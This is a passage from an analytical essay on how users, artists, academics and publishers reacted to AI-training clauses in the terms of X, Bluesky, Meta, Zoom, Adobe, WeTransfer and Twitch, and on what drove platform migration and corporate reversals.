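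People can join Bluesky without leaving X. TheWrap's *Bluesky Mocks X, Has ‘No Intention’ of Training AI With User Data* (2024) reported an estimate by Sensor Tower, a market research company, that X's daily users rose 5% after the election. Sensor Tower also put X's monthly users at 318 million in October. Even if each of the roughly 13 million accounts Bluesky gained between late October and December had belonged to someone who quit X, X would have lost only about 4% of its monthly users.

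### How much the AI clause caused

Researchers explain the autumn growth differently. Seckin and colleagues link it to the blocking change and the election, and don't list the AI clause as a cause. *A Blue Start* (Smith, Amburg and colleagues, 2025) lists the AI clause among key events in Bluesky's history but leaves out the election. Both teams matched bursts of activity to events by date, which can't separate the effects of two events ten days apart.

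July 2024 is a better test, because AI training was in the news but there was no election, change to blocking or Texas clause. Neither team reports a surge on Bluesky that month, so AI training alone doesn't seem to have driven large numbers of people there. However, users could still switch the training off in July, and by November many feared they no longer could.

Where people went also suggests that AI training wasn't the main reason most of them left X. Many went to Threads, which Scire reported was growing faster than Bluesky. Threads belongs to Meta, which also trains AI on public posts and gave Americans no opt-out. Moving there would have done little to keep their posts out of AI training, though they may not have known that.

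Some people who blamed the terms were not objecting to the AI clause. The television journalist Don Lemon objected to the clause sending disputes to Texas courts. According to CryptoSlate, so did the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that X had sued. The actress Gabrielle Union mentioned both the terms and "the return of volatile figures", while Stephen King called the site "too toxic".

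A researcher could separate the causes by studying a group that had a strong reason to leave X over one of them and less reason to leave over the others. Japanese illustrators, for example, had as much reason as American ones to dislike the AI clause, but much less reason to leave over a US election or a Texas court. If they joined Bluesky at a higher rate than other Japanese users that autumn, AI training would be a likely explanation. Seckin and colleagues found that new profiles in October were mostly in English, whereas Japanese had dominated in February. That is weak evidence against a large Japanese reaction, but it doesn't show how illustrators in particular responded.

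I think the AI clause was a real reason for some artists to leave and a minor one for most other people.

### What academics did

*Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (Quelle, Denker and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the move. It matched accounts across the two platforms and found that 18% of 276,431 academics on X had joined Bluesky by December 2024.

Quelle and colleagues identified five surges, defined as days when at least 150 academics joined and the number was far above the average for the previous 30 days. In the largest, from 6 to 14 November, 6,077 academics joined. The researchers attribute this surge to the election, and it ended the day before X's terms took effect. But the election had already raised the 30-day average, so a moderate reaction to the terms might not have counted as a surge.

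October is more informative because no earlier surge had raised the average. X announced the AI clause, the requirement to bring disputes in Texas courts, and the blocking change that month, and together they did not produce a surge among academics.

A judge in Brazil suspended X there on 30 August 2024, creating a natural experiment. About 7% of Brazilian academics in the study joined Bluesky within 30 days, compared with 0.37% across the whole network. Academics elsewhere who followed at least four Brazilians also became more likely to join than those who followed none. The ban had not cut them off from X, so they were probably reacting to their contacts' departure.

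The researchers found this kind of influence throughout the period. An academic's chance of joining on a given day roughly doubled if someone she followed had joined the day before, and the effect faded within a week. This makes the AI clause's contribution harder to measure. If an illustrator left over AI training and two friends left because she had, the clause contributed to all three moves, but only one of them would cite it in a survey.

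Academics who had posted about AI were more likely to move, even after the researchers allowed for their field, activity and other topics. The AI clause may not be the reason, because the researchers collected the posts in January 2023, long before X announced the clause. The posts may have been enthusiastic or critical, and people who discuss AI may pay more attention to how technology companies behave. Arts and humanities scholars joined Bluesky at more than twice the rate of medical researchers (31% compared with 13%), which could reflect objections from creative people or a difference in politics.

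By early 2025, 18.6% of the academics who had joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, compared with 11.5% of those who had not joined. Quelle and colleagues describe those who kept both accounts as hedging, because they could try Bluesky without giving up their audience on X. Unless they changed their settings, their old posts on X remained available for training Grok.

### The Boston University thesis

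*How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media Users Dynamics*, a Boston University master's thesis (Liu, 2026), directly examines the reaction to the AI clause. Liu collected 7,522 posts from 24 X accounts between mid-September and mid-December 2024. The accounts belonged to artists and other creators, scholars, developers and news outlets. Liu also collected a few hundred posts from a comparison group of sports accounts.

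Liu gave each post an anxiety score between −1 and 1. The score was a weighted average of a language model's rating (60%) and a rating based on a list of anxious words and phrases (40%).

According to the thesis, anxiety began among creators and spread to other groups, then engagement fell and more people intended to leave. Posts about privacy risks drew nearly four times as much engagement as other posts. Creators' activity peaked at about 140 posts a day in early November, then fell below its September level after the terms took effect.

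The evidence for these findings is thin. Liu found the accounts by searching for posts about the terms, privacy and AI after the announcement, so they were bound to show more interest in those subjects than sports accounts did. The list of anxious words includes "scraping" and "exploit", so a calm explanation of web scraping could score as anxious. The developer group started with only two accounts.

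The weakest claim is that anxiety spread. Liu's map of replies and other interactions shows almost no contact between the groups, and the thesis describes them as reacting in parallel. They may all have read the same announcement. The peak in creators' posts also came around the election, and the thesis doesn't separate the effects of the two events. Together, all the accounts posted slightly more in the month after the terms took effect than in the month before the announcement (2,148 posts compared with 2,038), so the decline among creators was not general.

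Liu's most useful result is that only about 20% of the people who said they would leave X stopped posting there. The rest carried on or came back after a short break. With 24 accounts, that 20% can't be more than five people, and Liu followed them only until mid-December. Liu also identified people who planned to leave by searching for the names of rival sites, so an artist who only added her Bluesky address to her profile could have been counted. Still, the result agrees with the much larger study of academics, most of whom joined Bluesky without deleting their X accounts.

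### Bluesky's promise

On the day X's terms took effect, Bluesky posted that it had heard artists' concerns about other platforms. "We do not use any of your content to train generative AI," it wrote, adding that it had "no intention of doing so".

The statement appealed to artists, many of whom were looking for another platform, because it directly addressed their complaint. Bluesky said, in effect, that it would not use their pictures to build an image generator that competed with them. But Bluesky could change its intentions, and it had stated them in a social media post, not in a contract. The statement also covered only what Bluesky itself would do.

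Bluesky's design makes it unusually easy for outsiders to copy posts. The network keeps each user's posts, likes and follows in a public file, so that users can move to another host and other developers can build apps that display their posts. It also provides a "firehose", which *MurkySky* (2025) describes as giving access to the full stream of messages on the platform. Anyone can collect the data without an account or Bluesky's permission.

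On 26 November, eleven days after the promise, the news site 404 Media reported that an employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had published a dataset of a million Bluesky posts for machine-learning research. The employee, Daniel van Strien, had collected the posts from the firehose, and the dataset included identifiers for the people who wrote them. After many of those people complained, he removed it and apologised for violating principles of transparency and consent. Other people then published larger collections. None of this broke Bluesky's promise, because Bluesky had not collected the posts.

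Academic researchers have since collected data on a much larger scale. In the autumn of 2025, Smith and colleagues downloaded about 36.5 million repositories to study who follows whom. Their universities' ethics boards waived the consent requirement, and the researchers argue that contacting everyone for permission would have put users' privacy at greater risk. They removed names and published only the links between accounts, not the posts. A company that wanted to train a chatbot could have collected the same files, though the researchers had no plan to do so.

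X trains on users' posts and bans outsiders from scraping them, whereas Bluesky doesn't train on posts but lets anybody copy them. Moving to Bluesky therefore makes sense for someone who objects to a platform profiting from her work without asking, but it does much less for an illustrator who fears imitation.

### Signals of a user's wishes

In March 2025 Bluesky published a proposal, *User Intents for Data Reuse*, for recording people's wishes in a form that software can read. A user could allow, refuse, or leave unset each of four uses of her data: generative AI, bulk datasets, public archives, and bridging, which means passing posts to other social networks. Her choices would go in her repository, so anyone who downloaded her posts would also receive her choices.

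The proposal gave outsiders no access they didn't already have, though some users took it as a retreat from the promise. Its weakness is that it relies on outsiders to cooperate. Like robots.txt, the signal is a request to stay away that software can ignore. A university or a well-known AI company might respect it to protect its reputation, but an anonymous scraper has little reason to.

The proposal also leaves open how to treat people who never set a preference. If scrapers take silence as permission, the signal becomes another opt-out that most people won't find. The signal could have more force in the EU, where copyright law lets companies copy published work for data mining unless the owner has reserved their rights, for instance in a machine-readable form. A court might have to decide whether a Bluesky setting is enough to reserve those rights.

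### Who stayed on Bluesky

Nobody has published a count of how many people who moved in 2024 were still active in 2026, but Bluesky's public data sets an upper limit. *Bluesky this week* (2026), from the tracking site bskycheck, reports 2.74 million active accounts in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, of which 1.29 million posted. Even if all the active accounts dated from 2024, they would be about 11% of the 25.9 million accounts Bluesky had in December 2024. The true share must be lower, because some active accounts are newer. However, public records miss people who read without posting or liking anything.

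Daily activity seems to have fallen too. Seckin and colleagues found that about 15% of accounts were active each day after the 2024 election, or nearly four million people if Bluesky had 26 million accounts. bskycheck's *Bluesky in numbers* (2026) puts the number of active accounts at 1.1 million on Saturday, 24 October 2026. That count may be incomplete, since the site recorded 2.5 million posts that day and 3.4 million on a Saturday three weeks later, but the difference between four million and 1.1 million is large enough that a real decline is likely.

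Academics who quickly found their old X contacts on Bluesky tended to stay longer. Those who followed 10 percentage points more of their available X contacts on their first day were active on about 13% more days. Keen users probably look up more contacts anyway, so this doesn't prove that reconnecting kept them there. But it fits what happened in Brazil, where Seckin and colleagues think most people who joined Bluesky during the ban went back to X once it returned.

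### What X changed in January 2026

X kept the AI clause when it revised its terms on 15 January 2026. The licence now covered chats with Grok, so CryptoSlate warned in a headline that X could share those chats with everyone and that there was "no opt out". The licence is broad enough to permit sharing, but the headline is misleading about training, because users could still refuse that through the Grok setting.

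The same revision banned bypassing the controls on X's AI, including by "jailbreaking", or wording a request so that a chatbot ignores its safeguards. It also gave users two years instead of one to bring claims under state law, but applied the Texas courts rule to disputes already pending. X kept its limits on class actions and its $100 cap on damages. An American who believed that X had ignored her opt-out would therefore probably have to sue on her own in Tarrant County, and the damages might not cover her travel.

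## Meta's 2026 terms and other changes withdrawn after protest

X kept its AI clause despite the protests of 2024. When Meta faced a similar outcry in October 2026, it reworded its new terms a day after the first press report and shelved them within three weeks. But Meta trains AI on people's posts under different terms.

### What the new terms would have allowed

Meta's commercial terms are a separate contract for people who use its products for business. Kubicki (2026) explains in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* that business use includes managing a Facebook Page, an Instagram account or a WhatsApp channel for a business, even if the business never buys an advertisement.

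On 15 October, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported that a new version due on 30 October would let Meta crawl websites linked to these accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) reproduces the clause, under which a business would authorise Meta to copy any pages "associated with your products or services" and use them to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products.

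Suppose the heron photographer sells prints from her own website and promotes them through an Instagram business account. Under the clause, Meta could have copied every picture and description in her shop, including those she had never posted on Instagram. According to News/Media Alliance's *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta would have treated continued use as acceptance, and a business that objected would have had to stop using Meta's products commercially.

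A contract would help Meta in court, though Meta doesn't need one to crawl public pages. American judges have disagreed about whether AI training is fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. A company that already has permission doesn't need the exception. Heer (2026), in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, suggested that the clause was meant to protect Meta if the fair use argument failed. Maria Pallante, head of the Association of American Publishers, argued that by asking for permission Meta was "implicitly acknowledging" that it needed it. Her argument is slightly overstated, since cautious lawyers often ask for permissions their clients may not need.

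Meta spokesman Andy Stone wrote that the company wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites so that it could recommend advertisements and other content, and that the update was "not about scraping news sites". The clause was much broader than that, although advertising systems do need information such as whether an item is still in stock. The News/Media Alliance pointed out that Meta's definition of its products includes its AI assistant.

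### From rewording to pause

On 16 October, Meta deleted the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to "advertising and business products". But the new version still let Meta "develop" and "improve" those products, which a company can do by training a model. Nieman Lab, quoted in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026), reported that legal experts thought the new wording still allowed broad scraping and might override websites' robots.txt files.

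The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 American publishers, wrote to Meta on 22 October to demand that it withdraw the terms. Meta had said publishers could still block its crawlers. The Alliance replied that publishers generally have to allow Meta's advertising crawler for their advertisements to work, and that the terms didn't limit what Meta could do with the pages this crawler collected. The Alliance wanted publishers to be able to opt in to scraping separately from opening a business account.

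The next day Meta postponed the terms to 20 November. On 28 October Stone promised "a full consultation with industry groups and leaders" and said Meta might delay the terms further. The Los Angeles Times reported on 3 November that Meta had paused them. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that by 5 November Meta had taken down the preview and posted a notice that the updates were "now paused" and its existing terms remained in effect. Meta did not promise to abandon the changes, and said it would provide a further update.

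### What the pause left in place

Cole reported in late October that many artists and small business owners were livid that Meta was giving itself permission to train AI on their content, including their websites. Much of the permission covering websites would have been new. ABC News' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026) pointed out that Meta had already been training on public Facebook and Instagram posts for years.

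| Material | Before October 2026 | Under the first version of the new terms | After the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts on Facebook and Instagram | Meta trains on them | No change | No change |
| Website of a business that advertises with Meta | Meta may crawl it, including for training | Meta may crawl it, including for training | Same as before October |
| Website of a business that has an account but doesn't advertise | No crawling clause | Meta may crawl it, including for training | No crawling clause |

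The middle row comes from Meta's advertising terms of August 2025, which were still in force according to *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026). An artist who has paid to promote a post has probably accepted them. Meta may still train on the website in the last row, even though no clause covers it, because Meta also trains on publicly available data.

The terms were easy to misunderstand. Many artists sell through business accounts, so the new clause would have applied to their websites, while the older practice already applied to their posts. Cole's guide to Meta's European objection form presented it as a way to respond to the new terms. However, the form covers people's personal information, so it probably would not have released a business from a clause about its website.

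After Meta paused its "AI training terms", it could still use an illustrator's Instagram pictures just as it had in September. If she had heard about the pause, she might reasonably have concluded that her pictures were now safe.

### Which pressure moved Meta

Several groups put pressure on Meta at once, but the dates help to separate their effects.

| Pressure | Date | What Meta had already done |
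|---|---|---|
| Nieman Lab's first report | 15 October | Nothing |
| British politicians and German publishers call on regulators to pause the terms | By 21 October | Removed "train" |
| The News/Media Alliance's letter | 22 October | Removed "train" |
| Injunction in Norway | 28 October | Postponed the terms to 20 November |
| UK competition inquiry opens | 30 October | Promised to consult publishers and put the terms on hold |

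Nieman Lab's report and the reaction to it probably caused the rewording on 16 October, since no court had ruled and no regulator had opened an inquiry. Nieman Lab covered the rewording on 17 October, six days before the postponement. Cole (2026), in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*, instead puts the rewording after the postponement, which would leave more room for other causes.

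Meta postponed the terms after publishers had organised. *Meta Delays The Terms That Let It Crawl Business Sites* (Southern, 2026) linked the delay to complaints made to EU and UK regulators, and *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely* (Hutchinson, 2026) attributed it to regulators' questions.

In Norway, ten media companies brought the case and 180 supported it, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026). The Oslo District Court suspended the new terms until it could fully assess whether they were legal. The Norwegian Media Businesses' Association said the court had agreed that Meta was dominant in its market and that the terms were unreasonable.

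The court ruled on the same day Stone promised to consult publishers, and Tameez says the ruling came after the promise. But Meta already knew about the lawsuit and may have expected to lose. The injunction applied only to Norway, so Meta could have exempted Norwegian businesses and gone ahead elsewhere. A Brazilian court had also blocked the terms before Meta posted its notice, which made country-by-country exemptions less practical.

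The UK's Competition and Markets Authority is investigating whether Meta has abused a dominant position. Bot Mutiny's *UK CMA Opens Investigation Into Meta's Commercial Terms* (2026) notes that, according to the authority, Meta had already put its new terms on hold, so the opening of the inquiry can't have caused the hold. The prospect of an inquiry could have, since the Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, had complained to the authority beforehand. British law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, or about $16 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue. The inquiry also covers Meta's existing commercial terms, so Meta can't end it just by dropping the new ones.

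Artists protested too. Cowgirl Artists of America, an organisation for women who make Western art, called for a "Meta blackout". There appears to be no count of how many people took part, and Meta's public statements addressed publishers, partners and industry groups, not artists. The blackout may have helped keep the story in the news, but there is no sign that it changed Meta's plans by itself.

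The press most likely forced the rewording, while publishers and the threat of legal action probably did more to cause the delay and the pause. Publishers had trade associations, lawyers and a suitable legal argument. Under competition law, the issue is whether a dominant company is imposing unfair terms, so Meta can't fully answer a complaint by saying that publishers are free to leave. Individual users have mostly relied on data protection law, under which the court in Cologne let Meta train on their posts.

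The Norwegian publishers wanted more than a postponement. They asked Meta to respect their refusals to allow scraping, to use journalism in AI products only under separate, paid agreements, and not to make publishers who refused its terms less visible on its platforms. Without the last commitment, a newspaper could lose readers by refusing, which would make the right to refuse of little use.

### Artists who pulled back from Instagram

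Three weeks after the pause, CNN published interviews with more than a dozen artists under the same headline as BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026). Some had pulled back from Meta's platforms. Others had considered leaving, stopped posting for a while, or turned to Patreon and Substack, where fans can pay artists directly.

The new terms were only part of their complaint. Matty Burnham, a watercolour artist in the UK, told CNN that in 2024 he had found a Pinterest account making AI versions of his paintings and selling them through fake profiles, including on Facebook and Instagram. He traced the account to Ho Chi Minh City but never learned who ran it. Pausing the commercial terms doesn't help him, because an impostor doesn't need Meta's permission to copy his public pictures and put them into an image generator.

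Nobody appears to have counted how many artists left. Instagram doesn't publish records of user activity as Bluesky does, and a dozen interviews can't show how common a reaction is, particularly if journalists look for people with a story to tell. Comparing artists who have business accounts with those who have personal accounts might help, since the terms applied only to business accounts. But artists with personal accounts could have misunderstood the terms and stopped posting too, so the comparison might miss much of the reaction.

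The nearest general figure comes from Usercentrics, a privacy-technology company. PPC Land reports that it surveyed 11,000 consumers in seven countries in March 2026, and that about a quarter said they had cancelled a subscription, switched provider or spent less because of how a company used their data for AI. These answers are self-reported, and Usercentrics has an interest in the result. Switching between paid services that compete closely is also easier than leaving the platform where one's customers are.

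An artist can lose a lot of income by leaving Meta's platforms. Suppose, with invented figures, that an illustrator sells 200 prints a year, 150 of them to people who follow her on Instagram. If a third of those customers move to her newsletter, she keeps 50 of the 150 sales and her total falls to 100. She also loses a way to find new customers, since Patreon and Substack work best for reaching people who already like her pictures. And if someone is selling AI imitations of her work on Facebook, her leaving makes it harder for buyers to find the real artist.

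She could instead keep the account open and stop adding pictures to it. She would still be easy to find, and Meta would get nothing new to train on. Most of the Unsplash photographers who cut back did much the same.

### Zoom, Adobe and WeTransfer

The video-calling service Zoom also changed its terms after a protest about AI. In August 2023, users noticed that terms revised earlier that year let Zoom use customers' content for machine learning. Zoom quickly added a promise not to train AI on their audio, video or chats without consent. Some people still objected because the person who ran the account could consent for a whole meeting, and a guest who disagreed could only leave. Within days Zoom removed the exception for consent and stated that it did not use customers' calls, chats or shared files to train AI.

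In June 2024, Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, required users to accept updated terms to keep using its software. Under the terms, Adobe might access their work by "automated and manual methods", which many artists took to mean AI training. Adobe replied that it did not train Firefly, its image generator, on customers' work and that the change was mainly about checking for illegal material. Two weeks later it published new terms that ruled out training generative AI on customers' content, except for work they submitted to its stock-image marketplace.

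WeTransfer, a service for sending large files, had a similar dispute in July 2025. Its new terms would have let it use customers' files to improve "machine learning models that enhance our content moderation process". The company said it had only been considering using AI to detect harmful content, and within days it removed the reference to machine learning. The revised licence still covered "operating, developing, and improving the Service".

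These companies all said they had not been training generative AI on the material users were worried about. They could therefore drop the wording without losing any training data, and the dispute was largely about language lawyers had written to cover future needs. Zoom and Adobe also put their promises into their terms. Meta used X to announce most of its assurances about crawling, and the News/Media Alliance replied that if Meta meant them, it should not object to writing them into the contract.

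### Twitch and Instagram's image tool

Companies find it harder to back down when they want the data. In August 2026, users learned that Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site, would train Amazon's AI models on their streams unless they opted out. Twitch's chief product officer, Mike Minton, explained the default in a livestream: "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt-in" (Hawkins, 2026, *New Twitch Controversy Proves One Big Thing About AI*).

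Minton was exaggerating, since 7% of the Germans in noyb's survey wanted Meta to train on their data, but he was unusually frank about why companies prefer opt-outs. Twitch had not emailed users about the change either, partly because not everyone reads emails, but an email would still have reached more people than a setting they had to find themselves.

Minton called it "a good question" what would happen when someone who had opted out appeared in the stream of someone who had not, but he could not answer it. Twitch also had no plans to let streamers see who had opted out, so a streamer who wanted to respect a guest's choice would have to ask. In the livestream, Twitch clarified how the setting worked but defended the default.

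On 7 July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that let users mention any public Instagram account and put that account's photos into a new picture without needing the owner's permission. Meta removed the option three days later amid objections, admitting that it had "missed the mark".

The feature used photos to make new pictures, so, like the editing tools behind many deepfakes, it could do harm even if no model was trained on them. Meta removed the option, which ended that use within its own tool, and anyone could check that it was gone. But Meta kept the rest of Muse Image and continued to train on public posts. It didn't disclose how many pictures people had made with the feature or whose accounts they had used.

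### Whether trust recovered

No published survey appears to have measured trust in any of these companies before the dispute, during it and after the company changed course. Without all three measurements, nobody can tell how much trust the company lost or regained. A survey taken only afterwards might show that few people trust Meta, but few people trusted social media companies before October 2026 either.

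After a reversal, some users may decide that the company listens to complaints, while others may decide that it will take whatever it can until somebody notices, especially if it has a record of similar disputes. PPC Land describes another dispute from June 2026, in which the outdoor retailer REI found that Meta had enrolled its advertising account in an AI image tool by default. The tool deformed a bicycle in an REI advertisement, which ran for about a week before REI noticed. Someone who knew about REI and Muse Image would have had less reason to believe Meta's assurances in October.

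Users' later behavior is only a rough guide to how they felt. DeviantArt's artists continued to publish less after the site changed its default, but the site had kept its image generator. Adobe's revenue was 11% higher in the quarter after its dispute than a year earlier. Most customers may have forgiven the company or never been upset, but many had annual subscriptions, and in June 2024 the Federal Trade Commission sued Adobe, accusing it of hiding the fee for cancelling early.
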